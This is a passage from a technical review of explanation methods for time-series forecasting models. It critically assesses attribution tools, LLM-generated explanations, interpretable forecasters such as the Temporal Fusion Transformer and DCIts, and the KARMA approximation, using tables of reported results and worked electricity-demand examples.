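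In the paper's results, the networks with weaker correlations were more accurate, so strong correlations are not a sign of a good network. Higher learning rates (larger steps in training) produced weaker correlations, although the paper's introduction says the opposite. For the largest LSTM, the average error was 0.67 with the higher learning rate and 0.96 with the lower one.

### What the accuracy gains measure

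Fernández Pérez and colleagues report two improvements in accuracy, the first from retraining. The blurred triangles led them to abrupt falls in traffic, which were rare in the training data. They copied three days of training data, removed some readings to make the falls steeper, added the result to the training set and trained a new LSTM. The average error around abrupt falls dropped from 0.921 to 0.619, a reported gain of 32%, but the average error over the whole test set rose slightly, from 0.67 to 0.69.

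The retraining may not have needed AIChronoLens, because the researchers' plot of errors against changes in load shows the same weakness without any attributions. The new network also had a different output layer, so the added data may not account for the whole change.

The other improvement came from a second network, of a type designed for images, that predicts the forecaster's error from the correlations. The predicted error is then added to the forecast to correct it. The forecasters were DLinear, a linear model, and PatchTST, a transformer. Each took 60 past values as input and predicted 20 future ones.

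| Forecaster | Data | Squared error before correction | Squared error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | Traffic | 0.226 | 0.098 |
| PatchTST | Traffic | 0.109 | 0.074 |
| DLinear | Connected users | 0.210 | 0.197 |
| PatchTST | Connected users | 0.284 | 0.321 |

The headline gain of 39% is for DLinear on the traffic data, compared with the same forecaster without correction. The gain calculated from the table's figures is 57%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. In the table's last row, the correction made the forecasts worse.

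DLinear, the simplest forecaster, improved the most. Because it is linear, its scores are little more than a rescaled copy of its input. The correcting network may therefore have learned to forecast traffic from the readings, which a more powerful network can do better than a linear model. After correction, DLinear's error was close to that of PatchTST without correction. For DLinear, the correlations worked better than plain SHAP values as input to the correcting network. A comparison with the raw readings would show whether the attributions added anything.

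More accurate forecasts are useful to a network operator, but they don't show that anyone understands the forecaster better. The correcting network is itself hard to interpret, and the researchers didn't test whether the triangles help engineers diagnose errors faster or more accurately. AIChronoLens also handles only one variable, because its matrix compares the readings of a single series with each other. It can't explain a forecaster that uses both temperature and demand, and Fernández Pérez and colleagues leave the extension to several variables for future work. To explain a forecast of several steps, it repeats the whole procedure for each step.

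### Clusters and maps of explanations

An engineer who has to check thousands of forecasts can't read an explanation for each one. One solution is to group similar variables or explanations and examine a few from each group.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Network on Multi-dimensional Time-series Forecast*, built an interactive display of this kind for networks that forecast air pollution in Hong Kong. Two air-quality researchers worked with them for a year. The inputs are 15 kinds of measurement, such as wind speed and sulphur dioxide, in 40 areas around the target location, so there can be up to 600 variables. The display reduces them as follows:

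1. For each variable, compare the outputs of every hidden unit (a number inside the network) when the variable is low, medium or high with the unit's outputs overall. The largest gap between the distributions measures how strongly the unit and the variable are related.
2. Put variables with similar relations to the hidden units in the same cluster. Twelve clusters worked best for the network they examined.
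3. For each forecast, add up the absolute gradients of the variables in each cluster at each time step.

The reader then sees 12 numbers per time step instead of up to 600. The display shows each forecast as a dot and places forecasts with similar cluster scores close together. The reader can select a group of dots, or a single unusual one, to see the readings and the most important variables behind those forecasts.

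The first step uses the data as they are, without changing any inputs, so it can't distinguish variables that the network uses from variables that move with them. If fine dust rises in two neighbouring areas at once, both will seem related to the same hidden units even if the network doesn't use one of them. Putting them in one cluster is sensible, for the same reason that the sum over neighbouring lags is more stable than the individual scores. But the network may not use every variable in an important cluster. The cluster totals also have no signs.

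In *Visual Explanations with Attributions and Counterfactuals on Time Series Classification*, Schlegel, Oelke and colleagues (2023) make a similar map for classifiers, mainly for series with one variable. They compute attributions for a whole dataset and reduce each attribution map to a point in two dimensions. They do the same for the original series and their frequencies, so that users can compare the three plots. A user can test a guess about the network by picking a misclassified series, changing some of its values and seeing where the altered series lands. If it lands among the series of another class, the user learns something about the boundary between the classes.

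Such maps reduce many dimensions to two, and the result depends on the method and its settings. Schlegel and colleagues offer several methods because one they considered, UMAP, can produce misleading patterns when its settings are wrong. Neighbouring points also don't always come from similar inputs, as with the traffic forecaster, so one explanation may not represent the others in its group. Clustering can also be slow. Grouping the explanations of about 7,100 traffic windows, each with only 20 scores, took nearly 16 hours.

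### Adding up a reading's scores to find events

A forecaster that runs every hour uses the same reading many times, first at lag 1, then at lag 2, and so on. *Feature Importance for Time Series Data* proposes adding up all the scores that a reading receives while it remains in the window:

event score of the reading at time s = Σ over j = 1 to L of the score at lag j in the forecast made from the window in which that reading has lag j

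A spike in the event scores is meant to mark a moment that influenced many forecasts. Each reading gets one score instead of L, and an engineer can plot the scores directly below the original series.

Here too, positive and negative scores can cancel when they are added. In the electricity example, the first-hour weights for temperature are 1.5, −1.5 and 0.5, so a reading 2 °C above the baseline scores +3 in the first forecast that uses it, −3 an hour later and +1 an hour after that. Its event score is only +1, although it moved two forecasts by 3 megawatts each. A demand reading 10 megawatts above the baseline scores +6, +4 and 0, for an event score of +10. An engineer looking for readings that disturbed any forecast should add the absolute scores as well.

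In a linear model, the event score is the reading's deviation multiplied by the sum of the weights. The plot then has the same shape as the series, and a spike in the plot shows only that the series had a spike. The method becomes informative when a network responds differently to similar readings, for example when one cold morning barely changes its output and another changes it a lot. The method works only in hindsight, because a reading's score isn't complete until the reading has left the window.

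### Scoring trend, level and scale

Adding up scores can't recover a trend, because no single reading contains one. Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *C-SHAP for time series*, therefore split a series into parts with familiar meanings and compute Shapley values for the parts:

series = trend + level + scale × (slow changes + variance × fast changes)

The trend is a straight line fitted to the series, and the level is the average of what remains. The scale is the size of the largest remaining movement, and the variance describes how the size of the fast changes varies over the window. To remove a part, C-SHAP replaces it with the same part from a training series, reassembles the series and runs the model. It does this with 100 substitutes and averages the outputs. Six parts form only 2⁶ = 64 coalitions, so C-SHAP can compute exact Shapley values.

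Jutte and colleagues tested this on two kinds of model, both with a single input variable. One classified three-second recordings from a sensor above the knee as standing, walking, sitting or lying. It relied mainly on the level, which reflects the angle of the leg, and on the scale, which reflects how much the leg moves. The other was a regression model that used 100 pressure readings to estimate how long a simulated aircraft engine would last, and it relied most on the trend. An ordinary SHAP explanation of the engine model gave each of the 100 readings a small share of the credit and didn't reveal the trend.

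The evidence for these explanations is mostly that they are plausible. Jutte and colleagues compare them with human intuition but don't test whether removing a high-scoring part changes the output more than removing a low-scoring one. They also acknowledge that they did not run a user study.

The scores also depend on how the method defines each part. Take the earlier example of the forecaster 2x₁ − x₂, which predicts 115 after readings of 105 and 110, with a baseline of 100. The 15 megawatts above the baseline can be split between level and trend in several ways, depending on where the trend line crosses zero:

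| Trend line is zero at | Level | Credit to level | Credit to trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier reading | 105 | 5 | 10 |
| The midpoint | 107.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| The latest reading | 110 | 10 | 5 |

All three rows add up to 15 and describe the same forecaster, but the trend matters most in the first row and not in the last. Jutte and colleagues note that extracting the parts in a different order could also change the scores significantly. They chose other settings by eye, such as the width of the window for measuring variance. When they split a knee recording with a standard wavelet method instead, the explanation no longer had a separate score for scale, because the wavelets spread the size of the movement over several parts.

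Concept scores lose some detail about time. A score for the trend doesn't show whether the first or last hour mattered, whereas GRAIL's features belong to named regions. The number of parts also grows with the number of variables. For the wind-power network, six parts for each of seven variables would make 42 players, or about 4.4 trillion coalitions, so the method would have to sample them. The reader would get 42 × 24 = 1,008 scores per forecast instead of 8,064.

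### Components chosen for each sensor

*Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-Based Health Monitoring* (Kuschel, Vieluf and colleagues, 2026) uses different components for each variable. It divides heart rate into its average level and its beat-to-beat variability, and skin temperature into its level, its rises and its falls. With the components for skin conductance and movement, there are 11 in total. Each component must keep enough information to rebuild the original signal, so the variability component is the whole series of differences between beats rather than a single summary number.

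Instead of Shapley values, Kuschel and colleagues learn a mask with one weight between 0 and 1 for each component. The search minimises

average weight + 25 × max(0, |change in output| − 0.01)

It removes as much as it can while keeping the classifier's output within 0.01 of the original. An average signal from the training data always remains, so the classifier never receives a heart rate of zero. The classifier doesn't need retraining, unlike concept bottleneck models, which have to learn their concepts during training.

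The method was tested on an LSTM that distinguished rest from stepping in 14 people and on a transformer that detected epileptic seizures in 37 patients. The table shows how often replacing components with training averages changed the predicted class.

| Components replaced | Rest or stepping | Seizure detection |
|---|---|---|
| The most important one | 51.2% | 9.7% |
| The three most important | 50.2% | 15.5% |
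| All those judged unimportant | 0.2% | 0% |

The strong result in the last row mostly confirms that the search worked, because the search requires the output to stay almost the same when it removes unimportant components. The first row is more informative because it shows that the LSTM depended almost entirely on the average heart rate, whereas the seizure detector had several sources of evidence and usually gave the same answer when any one of them was removed. An explanation of the seizure detector that named only its top component would therefore be misleading.

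Experts who choose the components may find only what they expected. Kuschel and colleagues warn of this confirmation bias and recommend including components that seem irrelevant. In their own results, average skin temperature received a weight of 0.127, close to that of the average movement level (0.135), although no established sign of a seizure involves skin temperature. They suspect a flaw in the data, such as blankets covering the patients' wrists. They would have missed this if they had limited the components to known seizure signs.

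All these tests used classifiers, except the one on the engine model. To explain a model that forecasts electricity demand, someone would have to decide which components to use, and each forecast step would need its own scores or weights. C-SHAP's scores have signs and add up to the change in output, but the weights from Kuschel and colleagues, like most masks, have no signs and don't add up to that change.

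### Sentences written by rules

A list of concepts still needs interpreting, and many people would prefer a sentence. An early system for writing one came from Munir, Siddiqui and colleagues (2019), in *TSXplain*. It explains a classifier that labels machine recordings as normal or abnormal:

1. Use absolute gradients to find the readings with the most influence on the output.
2. Compute ordinary statistics of the series, such as the number of peaks and the largest shift in level.
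3. Combine the two in sentences according to fixed rules, with a short version for novices and a detailed one for experts.
4. Replace the named readings with a straight line between their neighbours and run the classifier again. If the label changes, the system reports high confidence in its explanation, and otherwise low confidence.

The last step is useful because readers can see whether the text passed a test. The system was tested on 1,511 abnormal recordings that the classifier had labelled correctly. Smoothing over only the named reading changed the label in 73.0% of them, and also smoothing over the readings on either side changed it in 87.3%. The recordings were artificial, and each anomaly was an isolated spike, so removing the spike left a normal series. Forecasts rarely depend on a single reading.

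Munir and colleagues also showed 20 explanations to seven experts and six novices. The participants described the texts as relevant and correct in most of their answers, but the experts called them insufficient in 20% of theirs and the novices in 22.5%. They could check that the temperature had a spike where the text described one, but not whether the classifier had used it. Much of the text would be the same for any classifier, because the statistics describe the recording. The survey didn't compare the texts with heatmaps, so it doesn't show that sentences were more helpful.

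### Sentences written by language models

Fixed rules produce stiff text, and someone has to write new rules for each task. A language model can write more natural text from the same scores. In the master's thesis *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Deep Time Series Classification Models*, Pourghasem (2025) tested this on two classifiers with Llama 3, an openly available model from 2024.

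In the first test, the correct answer was known. Each series had three variables and 80 time steps, and the class depended on whether one variable contained a spike. Given all 240 scores, the language model sometimes named a range of time steps when only one mattered. When a series had no spike, nearly all the scores were close to zero, but the model still called something important. Stating a threshold for importance didn't solve the problem. In some texts the model described scores below the threshold as above it, and in others it wrote that nothing was influential and then named influential steps.

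The solution was to have ordinary code make the decision instead of the language model. The code sorted the scores into three bands by size and passed on only those in the upper two. The table shows how faithful the descriptions were to the scores, rated from 1 to 5 within the project, for ten series of each kind.

| Input to the language model | Series without a spike | Series with a spike |
|---|---|---|
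| All scores and a threshold | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| Only the scores selected by code | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The second test used recordings from a phone worn at the waist and produced a different error. After Pourghasem told the language model what each sensor measured, it began to treat scores as sensor readings. In one case, it wrote that a strong upward acceleration had led the classifier to label the person as standing. The number was a high score for that reading, which does not measure the size of the acceleration. An instruction not to infer movements from the scores stopped these errors in the texts Pourghasem examined.

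A person caught all of these errors by comparing the texts with the scores, which is practical for a few dozen examples but not for a system that explains every forecast. Current language models are much stronger than Llama 3 and would probably make fewer mistakes with 240 numbers, but a forecaster can return thousands. A language model can also add a familiar story about people or weather even when its arithmetic is correct.

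### Can readers tell when a sentence is wrong?

Twelve people, nine of them not experts in explainable AI, then compared the language model's texts with sentences from a fixed template. The template copied its statements directly from the scores, so it couldn't invent anything. Participants preferred the language model's text in 78% of comparisons. The non-experts also rated it as more faithful to the scores, even though the template was completely faithful. The three experts rated the two about equally faithful, but found the language model's text clearer and more helpful.

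The study is small, and its significance tests treat repeated ratings from the same person as independent, which overstates the certainty of the results. The template for non-experts also listed at most three variables, so these readers had some reason to find it incomplete. Still, readers seem to have judged whether an explanation was true partly by how well it was written. This is a serious objection to fluent explanations, because invented ones can also be well written.

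The electricity example shows how a sentence can misrepresent the scores. "Warm weather had little effect on the next hour's forecast" fairly summarizes the total of +1 but omits the scores of +3 and −3. "Demand will rise because people are turning on their air conditioning" adds an unsupported cause, since the forecaster has no data on air conditioning. "The latest temperature raised the forecast by 3 megawatts, compared with a temperature of 20 °C" is less elegant, but anyone can check it against the table.

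Software could automate that check by comparing every input, number and sign in a text with the scores. Pourghasem suggests automated fact-checking of this kind, which would be especially useful for signs because the language model put little emphasis on the difference between positive and negative scores. Such checking would catch invented numbers more easily than omissions. A text that mentions only the latest demand and the latest temperature seems complete, like the two-reading mask, because the omitted scores cancel out. Stating the total of the omitted scores with their signs ignored, 6 megawatts, would at least warn the reader that something was missing.

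A text that matches every score can still be wrong about the network, because the scores may be wrong. For the transformer that classified the spike data, temporal integrated gradients had an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.963, while Dynamask had 0.005. A language model would have described Dynamask's scores just as fluently. Checking the text against the scores can't reveal errors in the scores themselves, so they need their own test, such as altering the readings the text names and running the network again, as TSXplain did.

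In Pourghasem's study, non-experts found text and plots together most helpful in 68% of cases, and experts in 81%. Showing both lets a reader check a sentence against the plot. But the sentences are mainly for people who can't interpret the plots, so those readers can't make this check.

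## Using a readable model instead of a table of scores

Attribution scores can misdescribe a network because a method separate from it computes them. To avoid this, researchers can build a forecaster whose parts a person can read, or keep the trained network and fit a simpler model to its forecasts. LIME fits a linear formula to the forecasts near one input, and KARMA, a newer method, fits a simpler model to the whole network.

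### The weights inside the Temporal Fusion Transformer

Lim, Arık and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting*, designed an early readable forecaster for several steps ahead. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, or TFT, works in four stages:

1. Turn each variable at each time step into a list of numbers. Compute a positive weight for each variable, with the weights adding up to 1, and combine the lists in those proportions.
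2. Pass the results through an LSTM, so that each time step picks up information from the steps before it.
3. For each forecast step, compute positive attention weights for the earlier time steps, again adding up to 1, and combine the steps in those proportions.
4. Predict a low, a middle and a high value for each forecast step.

An ordinary transformer has several sets of attention weights, each applied to different content, so no single set shows which hours mattered. Lim and colleagues apply every set to the same content and average the weights, which produces a single table of weights by lag and forecast step.

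A TFT with the dimensions of the wind-power network has 7 × 48 = 336 variable weights and 48 × 24 = 1,152 attention weights on past hours, for a total of 1,488 numbers instead of 8,064 scores. The total is smaller because the TFT keeps variables and forecast steps in separate tables, so neither table shows which variable mattered for which forecast hour.

Lim and colleagues shorten the tables further by taking percentiles of the weights over a whole test set. In a model that forecasts grocery sales, past sales had a median weight of 0.324, national holidays 0.138 and the day of the week only 0.007. Yet the attention weights had a weekly pattern, so the network may have learned the weekly cycle from sales seven days earlier. The low weight therefore doesn't show that the day of the week is irrelevant to sales.

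The variable weights are also relative to the other inputs of the same type. On three of the four datasets, the TFT had only one fixed input, such as the customer's identity, so its weight was always 1.000. It would be 1.000 even if the network ignored that input.

Attention weights can also help find unusual periods. For each day, Lim and colleagues measure how far the attention weights p are from their average q, using the distance √(1 − Σ√(pq)). If the average is (0.5, 0.5) and one day's weights are (0.9, 0.1), the distance is 0.32. In a model that forecasts stock-market volatility, the distance rose above their threshold of 0.3 around the 2008 financial crisis.

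### Do attention weights explain a forecast?

Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, as in the 2019 papers *Attention is not Explanation* and *Attention is not not Explanation*. Barić and Horvatić take a middle position. They accept that attention can give useful information about relevance, but point out that the weights have no sign and are not coefficients in the formula for the forecast.

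The TFT's design gives more specific reasons for caution. After the LSTM stage, the numbers for the latest hour already contain information from earlier hours, so a high weight on that hour may partly reflect what happened the day before. A shortcut also carries the LSTM's results past the attention stage, and training determines how much the network relies on it. The network computes each variable's weight from all the variables together, so a variable with a weight near zero can still change the forecast by changing the weights of the others.

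The forecasts depend on the weights on the input variables. When Lim and colleagues replaced these with weights that stayed the same for every input, the error of the high forecasts rose by about 4% on average. This shows that letting the weights vary with the input makes the high forecasts more accurate, but not that the largest weights mark the most influential inputs. Testing that would require altering those inputs.

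The TFT was accurate for its time. Its median forecasts had 7% less error on average than the next best model's, so a readable model didn't have to be less accurate.

### DCIts: a signed coefficient for every pair of variables

DCIts, the nearly linear network from Barić and Horvatić, provides the signs that attention lacks. One part of it, the Focuser, reads the window and produces a mask F with values between 0 and 1. Another part, the Modeler, reads the masked window and produces signed coefficients B. For target variable n, source variable i and lag j, the forecast is

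ŷₙ = Σ over i and j of F(n, i, j) × B(n, i, j) × x(i, j)

If F is 0.75 and B is 0.8 for the latest demand reading, the combined coefficient is 0.6. Only this product matters to the reader, because a mask value of 1 and a coefficient of 0.6 would give the same forecast. The combined coefficients show which variable acts on which, at what lag and in what direction. The network computes a new set of them for every window.

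DCIts still has an implicit baseline of zero, because it multiplies the raw readings by the coefficients.

#### Tests with known coefficients

Barić and Horvatić tested DCIts on eight datasets they generated from known formulas. They trained the network five times from different random starting points and kept a coefficient only if its average was at least 1.95 times its standard deviation across the runs. The table shows some of the results.

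| Dataset | Effect | True coefficient | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent series | Series 3 on itself, lag 3 | 0.500 | 0.499 |
| One series drives all | Series 1 on series 4, lag 4 | 0.100 | 0.07 |
| Mixed effects | Series 1 on series 2, lag 2 | −1.000 | −0.94 |
| Mixed effects | Series 3 on series 4, lag 4 | −0.286 | −0.27 |
| Switching formulas | Series 4 on series 2, lag 2, when active | 0.667 | 0.666 |
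| Switching formulas | Series 1 on series 2, lag 5, when active | 0.800 | 0.796 |

The results in the last two rows are the most impressive. In those datasets, series 2 follows one formula when series 1 was high five steps earlier and another when it was low, and DCIts found both formulas. Most of the other datasets follow a single linear formula, which ordinary linear regression could recover. Barić and Horvatić recommend a linear model for such data.

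DCIts also made one clear error. In the switching dataset, series 1 alternates between constant levels of 0.2 and 0.7. DCIts estimated the constant for the low level correctly, but for the high level it used the same constant, 0.196, and added a coefficient of 0.49 on the series' latest value. While the series stays at 0.7, predicting 0.7 and repeating the latest value give almost the same forecast, so the data give little basis for choosing between the two formulas.

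The same ambiguity can arise whenever coefficients depend on the readings. A network that computes x₁ · x₂ can give x₁ a coefficient of x₂ and x₂ a coefficient of zero, or give x₁ a coefficient of zero and x₂ a coefficient of x₁, with the same forecast for every input. The coefficients describe the network's calculation exactly, but different coefficients may produce the same forecasts.

DCIts was more accurate than IMV-LSTM, another readable network, on seven of the eight datasets. Barić and Horvatić did not compare it broadly with unrestricted forecasters or test it on real data, so we don't know how much accuracy, if any, it gives up in practice to be readable.

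#### Too many readable parts

DCIts has C × C × L coefficients for a forecast of one step:

| Dimensions | C | L | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand example | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Five series, ten lags | 5 | 10 | 250 |
| Wind-power network | 7 | 48 | 2,352 |
| Traffic benchmark | 862 | 96 | 71,332,224 |

The mask doesn't shorten the table by itself, because the function that produces it never returns exactly zero. The network would also become huge. Its last layer computes every coefficient from 32 internal numbers, so for the traffic data that layer would need about 2.3 billion weights in the Focuser and the same number in the Modeler.

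To get a shorter summary, Barić and Horvatić add up the absolute coefficients over the lags and convert them to shares. This can be misleading when variables have different units. In the electricity example, the first-hour coefficients add up to 1.0 for demand and 3.5 for temperature, so temperature gets 78% of the total, although it contributed 1 megawatt and demand contributed 8. Measuring temperature in Fahrenheit would reduce its share to 66% without changing any forecast. The variables therefore need a common scale for their shares to be comparable.

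### GATSM: one curve for each variable

An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results, so a reader can plot the effect of temperature on its own. *Neural Additive Vector Autoregression Models for Causal Discovery in Time Series* (2020) had already used neural networks for such curves in time series. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Transparent Networks for Multivariate Time Series*, add attention in their model, GATSM. With one set of attention weights, its output is

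ŷ = Σ over variables c and lags j of a(j) × g_c( x(c, j) )

Here g_c is variable c's curve, which is the same at every lag, and a(j) is the weight of lag j. The reader gets the curves, the weights and their products.

This structure is much easier to read than a full table, but it can't represent some patterns. Because the weights are positive, a temperature of 22 °C has to push the forecast in the same direction at every lag, so one set of weights can't reproduce the scores of +3, −3 and +1 in the electricity example. GATSM can use several sets, which makes it more flexible but harder to read.

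The weights also depend on the whole series. A change in demand can alter an hour's weight, and with it the contribution of that hour's temperature, so the effects of demand and temperature aren't fully separate. Kim and colleagues define an additive time-series model as a sum of terms, each of which may depend on one reading and on the entire series so far. Any network fits this definition, because its output could be divided equally among the terms. GATSM is readable because its structure is narrower than the definition requires.

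Kim and colleagues compared 16 models on eight regression and classification datasets, and GATSM had the best average rank. A comparison with the transformer shows where GATSM did well. Higher scores are better on every measure.

| Dataset | Measure | GATSM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | R² | 0.493 | 0.263 |
| Heartbeat | AUROC | 0.843 | 0.690 |
| Mortality | AUROC | 0.853 | 0.844 |
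| Sepsis | AUROC | 0.797 | 0.789 |
| Rainfall | R² | 0.073 | 0.098 |
| Air quality | R² | 0.583 | 0.711 |
| LSST (astronomy) | Accuracy | 0.570 | 0.679 |
| NATOPS (gestures) | Accuracy | 0.956 | 0.967 |

GATSM won on the first four datasets. Two of these are small, and according to the GATSM paper, the order of events carries little information in the other two. GATSM lost on the four datasets where the paper reports important patterns over time. Those four most resemble forecasting, and the gap was large on two of them.

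### ConceptTS: forecasting through named concepts

C-SHAP scores concepts such as trend after a network is trained. Jiang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *ConceptTS*, build the concepts into the forecaster:

1. Give a language model a description of the task and statistics of the data. It proposes concepts, such as "is the sub-window cold?", and writes a short program for each that decides whether a stretch of data fits.
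2. Run the programs on the training data to label them. The language model has no further role.
3. Train a network to predict the probability of each concept. Each concept has one fixed list of numbers for "yes" and one for "no", and the network mixes the two according to the probability.
4. Train a decoder, another network, to turn the mixtures into a forecast.

The main version forecasts fine-dust pollution in Beijing for 96 hours. It uses 20 concepts for the past, 20 for the whole forecast period and 50 for each of 24 four-hour blocks, or 20 + 20 + 24 × 50 = 1,240 probabilities per forecast. The input has 2,016 readings, so the list of concept probabilities isn't much shorter. The probabilities also don't show how much each concept raised or lowered the forecast, because the decoder is an ordinary network. To test a concept's effect, Jiang and colleagues varied its probability from 0 to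 1 and observed how the forecast changed. Raising the probability of calm air raised the predicted pollution, as expected.

#### Accuracy and the bypass

A small side channel lets four additional numbers bypass the concepts. Using this channel incurs a penalty, and the strength of the penalty changes the results considerably. The table gives the average error in micrograms per cubic metre at one monitoring site.

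| Penalty on the side channel | Error, full model | Error, concepts only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.71 | 33.07 |
| 0.1 | 13.65 | 18.75 |
| 1.0 | 15.35 | 15.43 |

The best unrestricted model, a set of boosted trees, had an error of 12.34. The version of ConceptTS that actually forecasts through its concepts had an error of 15.43, which is 25% higher. Jiang and colleagues call ConceptTS competitive based on the version in the first row, which had an error of 12.71 but relies heavily on the side channel.

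All these models also received the true future values of the weather and of other pollutants. One of these pollutants is PM10, a category of dust that includes the fine dust being forecast. A real forecaster wouldn't have this information. Without any future values, the error of ConceptTS rose to 55.59.

ConceptTS came last of eight models on electricity load, with a standardised error of 0.350. The best model, another set of boosted trees, had an error of 0.153, and the TFT had 0.284. Jiang and colleagues attribute the result partly to a change in the data between training and testing, and partly to concepts that describe short stretches and miss daily and yearly cycles.

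#### Does the decoder use the concepts as named?

To check whether the decoder relied on the concepts, Jiang and colleagues turned off the side channel and replaced the predicted probabilities. Reversing the correct labels raised the error from 15.4 to 99.7, which shows that the decoder uses the concepts. The size of the increase is harder to interpret because reversing every label at once can produce combinations that describe impossible weather.

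The correct labels also made the forecasts worse, with an error of 23.3. The paper suggests that the probabilities distinguish degrees, such as "slightly cold" and "very cold". They may also carry information unrelated to the concept's name. In either case, a probability of 0.8 for "cold" doesn't mean exactly what a reader would expect.

Some concepts hardly affect the forecast. When Jiang and colleagues fixed all the concepts about the past at their average values, the error rose by 0.04. Fixing the concepts about the four-hour blocks raised it by 43.2. Their main example highlights a concept about the past, that pollution had fallen when the wind rose. This concept correctly describes the data but probably had almost no influence on the forecast.

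### KARMA: approximating a trained network

A company that already has an accurate forecaster may not want to replace it. Tunyi (2026), in *Global Explanations for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models via K-Order Markov Approximations*, approximates the trained network with a Markov chain of order K, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the last K states. The method is called KARMA:

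1. Divide each variable's range into two to five bins, such as low, medium and high.
2. Keep the last K readings of each variable, replace all the older ones with a baseline, and measure how much the forecast changes. Choose the smallest K for which the average change over many windows is below a tolerance ε, using whichever candidate baseline gives the smallest change.
3. For each recent history, such as "low, medium, high", estimate how often the network's forecast falls in each bin.

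The resulting probabilities answer questions like "after two hours of high demand, how often does the network forecast high demand again?" Tunyi derives five levels of explanation from them:

- **Variables:** how much each variable shifts the forecast probabilities, added up over lags.
- **Lags:** the same influence, shown separately for each lag.
- **Histories:** which recent sequences lead to unusual forecasts.
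- **Interventions:** how much the probabilities change when one variable at one lag is set to a particular bin.
- **Reliability:** how spread out the forecasts are for each history, and how many examples support the estimate.

Suppose the only variable is demand, with two bins, high and low, and K is 1. The network forecasts high demand in 80% of cases after high demand and in 20% after low demand, which averages to 50% over the two bins. The influence is half the sum of the two probabilities' absolute differences from the average, ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3.

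If the network did the opposite, and usually forecast low demand after high demand, the influence would also be 0.3. Because the lag profile has no sign, it can't show whether a network has learned momentum (a continuation of recent movement) or a return to the average, although Tunyi writes that it does. A reader has to look at the underlying probabilities to tell which.

#### When is an older lag really zero?

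KARMA gives every lag beyond K a score of zero, which Tunyi calls "mathematically zero within approximation error". Because the test uses an average, a lag can score zero and still affect some forecasts. Suppose older readings change the forecast by 10 megawatts in one window out of 200 and have no effect in the others. The average change is 0.05 megawatts. With a tolerance of 0.1, KARMA would give these readings a score of zero, even if the operator is asking about the one window where they were decisive.

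The number of lags also depends on the chosen tolerance. In the paper's main example, a convolutional network takes 24 hours of 11 Beijing air-quality variables as input. KARMA selected K = 4 with a tolerance of 0.049. The average change was 0.046, so a tolerance of 0.045 would have required more lags. Anyone reporting such a zero should therefore give the tolerance, and preferably also the largest change in any window.

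Even with four lags, three bins and 11 variables give 3⁴⁴ possible histories, or about 10²¹. KARMA uses only those that occur in the data, but many of them may occur just a few times.

A separate guarantee covers the influences within the last K lags, but the Beijing example doesn't meet its condition. Tunyi drops influences below a threshold λ, and the proof requires an upper bound on the estimation error that is below λ/4, or 0.00625 for the example's λ of 0.025. For the default estimator, that bound includes the average change from step 2, which is 0.046, so no amount of data would satisfy the condition. Tunyi notes that the condition is stricter than necessary and that KARMA found correct structures in artificial tests that violated it.

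#### Tests

The artificial tests used linear forecasters with known coefficients. KARMA found every true effect in four of five cases and 71% of them in the largest, which had eight variables. In the three larger cases, it ranked the inputs more accurately than TimeSHAP, WinIT, Dynamask and occlusion, though it beat WinIT by only 0.77 to 0.76 in the largest. Tunyi left out integrated gradients, a much simpler method, because it would have returned the exact coefficients in these tests.

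For real data, Tunyi took the quarter of time steps that each method ranked highest, replaced their values with estimates from earlier readings, and measured how much the forecast changed. A larger change is better.

| Data | Network | KARMA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformer | GRU (recurrent) | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Electricity transformer | LSTM | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Electricity transformer | Convolutional | 0.71 | 0.49 |
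| Beijing air quality | GRU (recurrent) | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Beijing air quality | LSTM | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Beijing air quality | Convolutional | 0.28 | 0.28 |

On exchange rates, every method scored close to zero. The results are mixed overall. The test measures only how well the methods choose time steps, not variables. KARMA can assign importance only to the latest K lags, so a comparison with a rule that always ranks the newest readings first would be useful too.

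Tunyi describes an extension to several forecast steps but doesn't test it. The extension treats the forecast as a sequence of bins, so a 24-step forecast with three bins per step has about 282 billion possible sequences. In practice, the user would have to choose a few steps to explain.

### Is a readable model worth the cost?

Kim and colleagues argue that post-hoc methods can give incorrect explanations and can't provide the inputs' actual contributions, which limits their use in areas such as health care. DCIts supports this argument best, because its coefficients produce the forecast. KARMA doesn't have this advantage because it is itself a post-hoc approximation and can be wrong about the network in any particular window.

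However, a readable part helps only if the forecast depends on it. ProtoTS, an earlier forecaster, compares each window with a set of typical situations and combines their forecast curves. Its similarity scores were supposed to explain the forecast, but when Jiang and colleagues tested it, the same situation ranked first for almost every window, and the average scores of all 12 situations were close to 1/12. Most of the information about the input passed through an additional multiplier that had no readable meaning. Forcing the scores to vary more reduced accuracy. This evidence comes from a competing project, but ConceptTS has a similar problem when the penalty on its side channel is low.

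The loss of accuracy depends on the task. Without future information, the Beijing forecasters had these errors at the same monitoring site:

| Forecaster | Average error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Crossformer | 54.78 | 81.95 |
| Informer | 55.04 | 86.67 |
| ConceptTS | 55.59 | 86.05 |
| LSTM | 55.91 | 85.99 |
| DLinear | 56.27 | 79.13 |
| TimeXer | 57.43 | 86.12 |
| iTransformer | 59.16 | 89.16 |

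DLinear, a plain linear model, had the lowest root mean squared error, which gives more weight to large mistakes, and an average error only 3% above the best. Using it instead of a more complex network would therefore lose little accuracy on these data. It makes sense to train a linear model first and see how much accuracy a deep network adds before trying to explain the network.

The harder objection to answer is that a readable model can still be too large to read. The grid operator's forecaster was linear, with every weight visible, and the operator still couldn't get a clear answer about the warm weather from the table. A full linear model for the traffic benchmark would have one weight for each of the 51 billion scores. Those weights would certainly be what produced the forecast, but they would need as much grouping and summarising as any table of attributions.

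## Testing whether shorter explanations are true and whether people understand them

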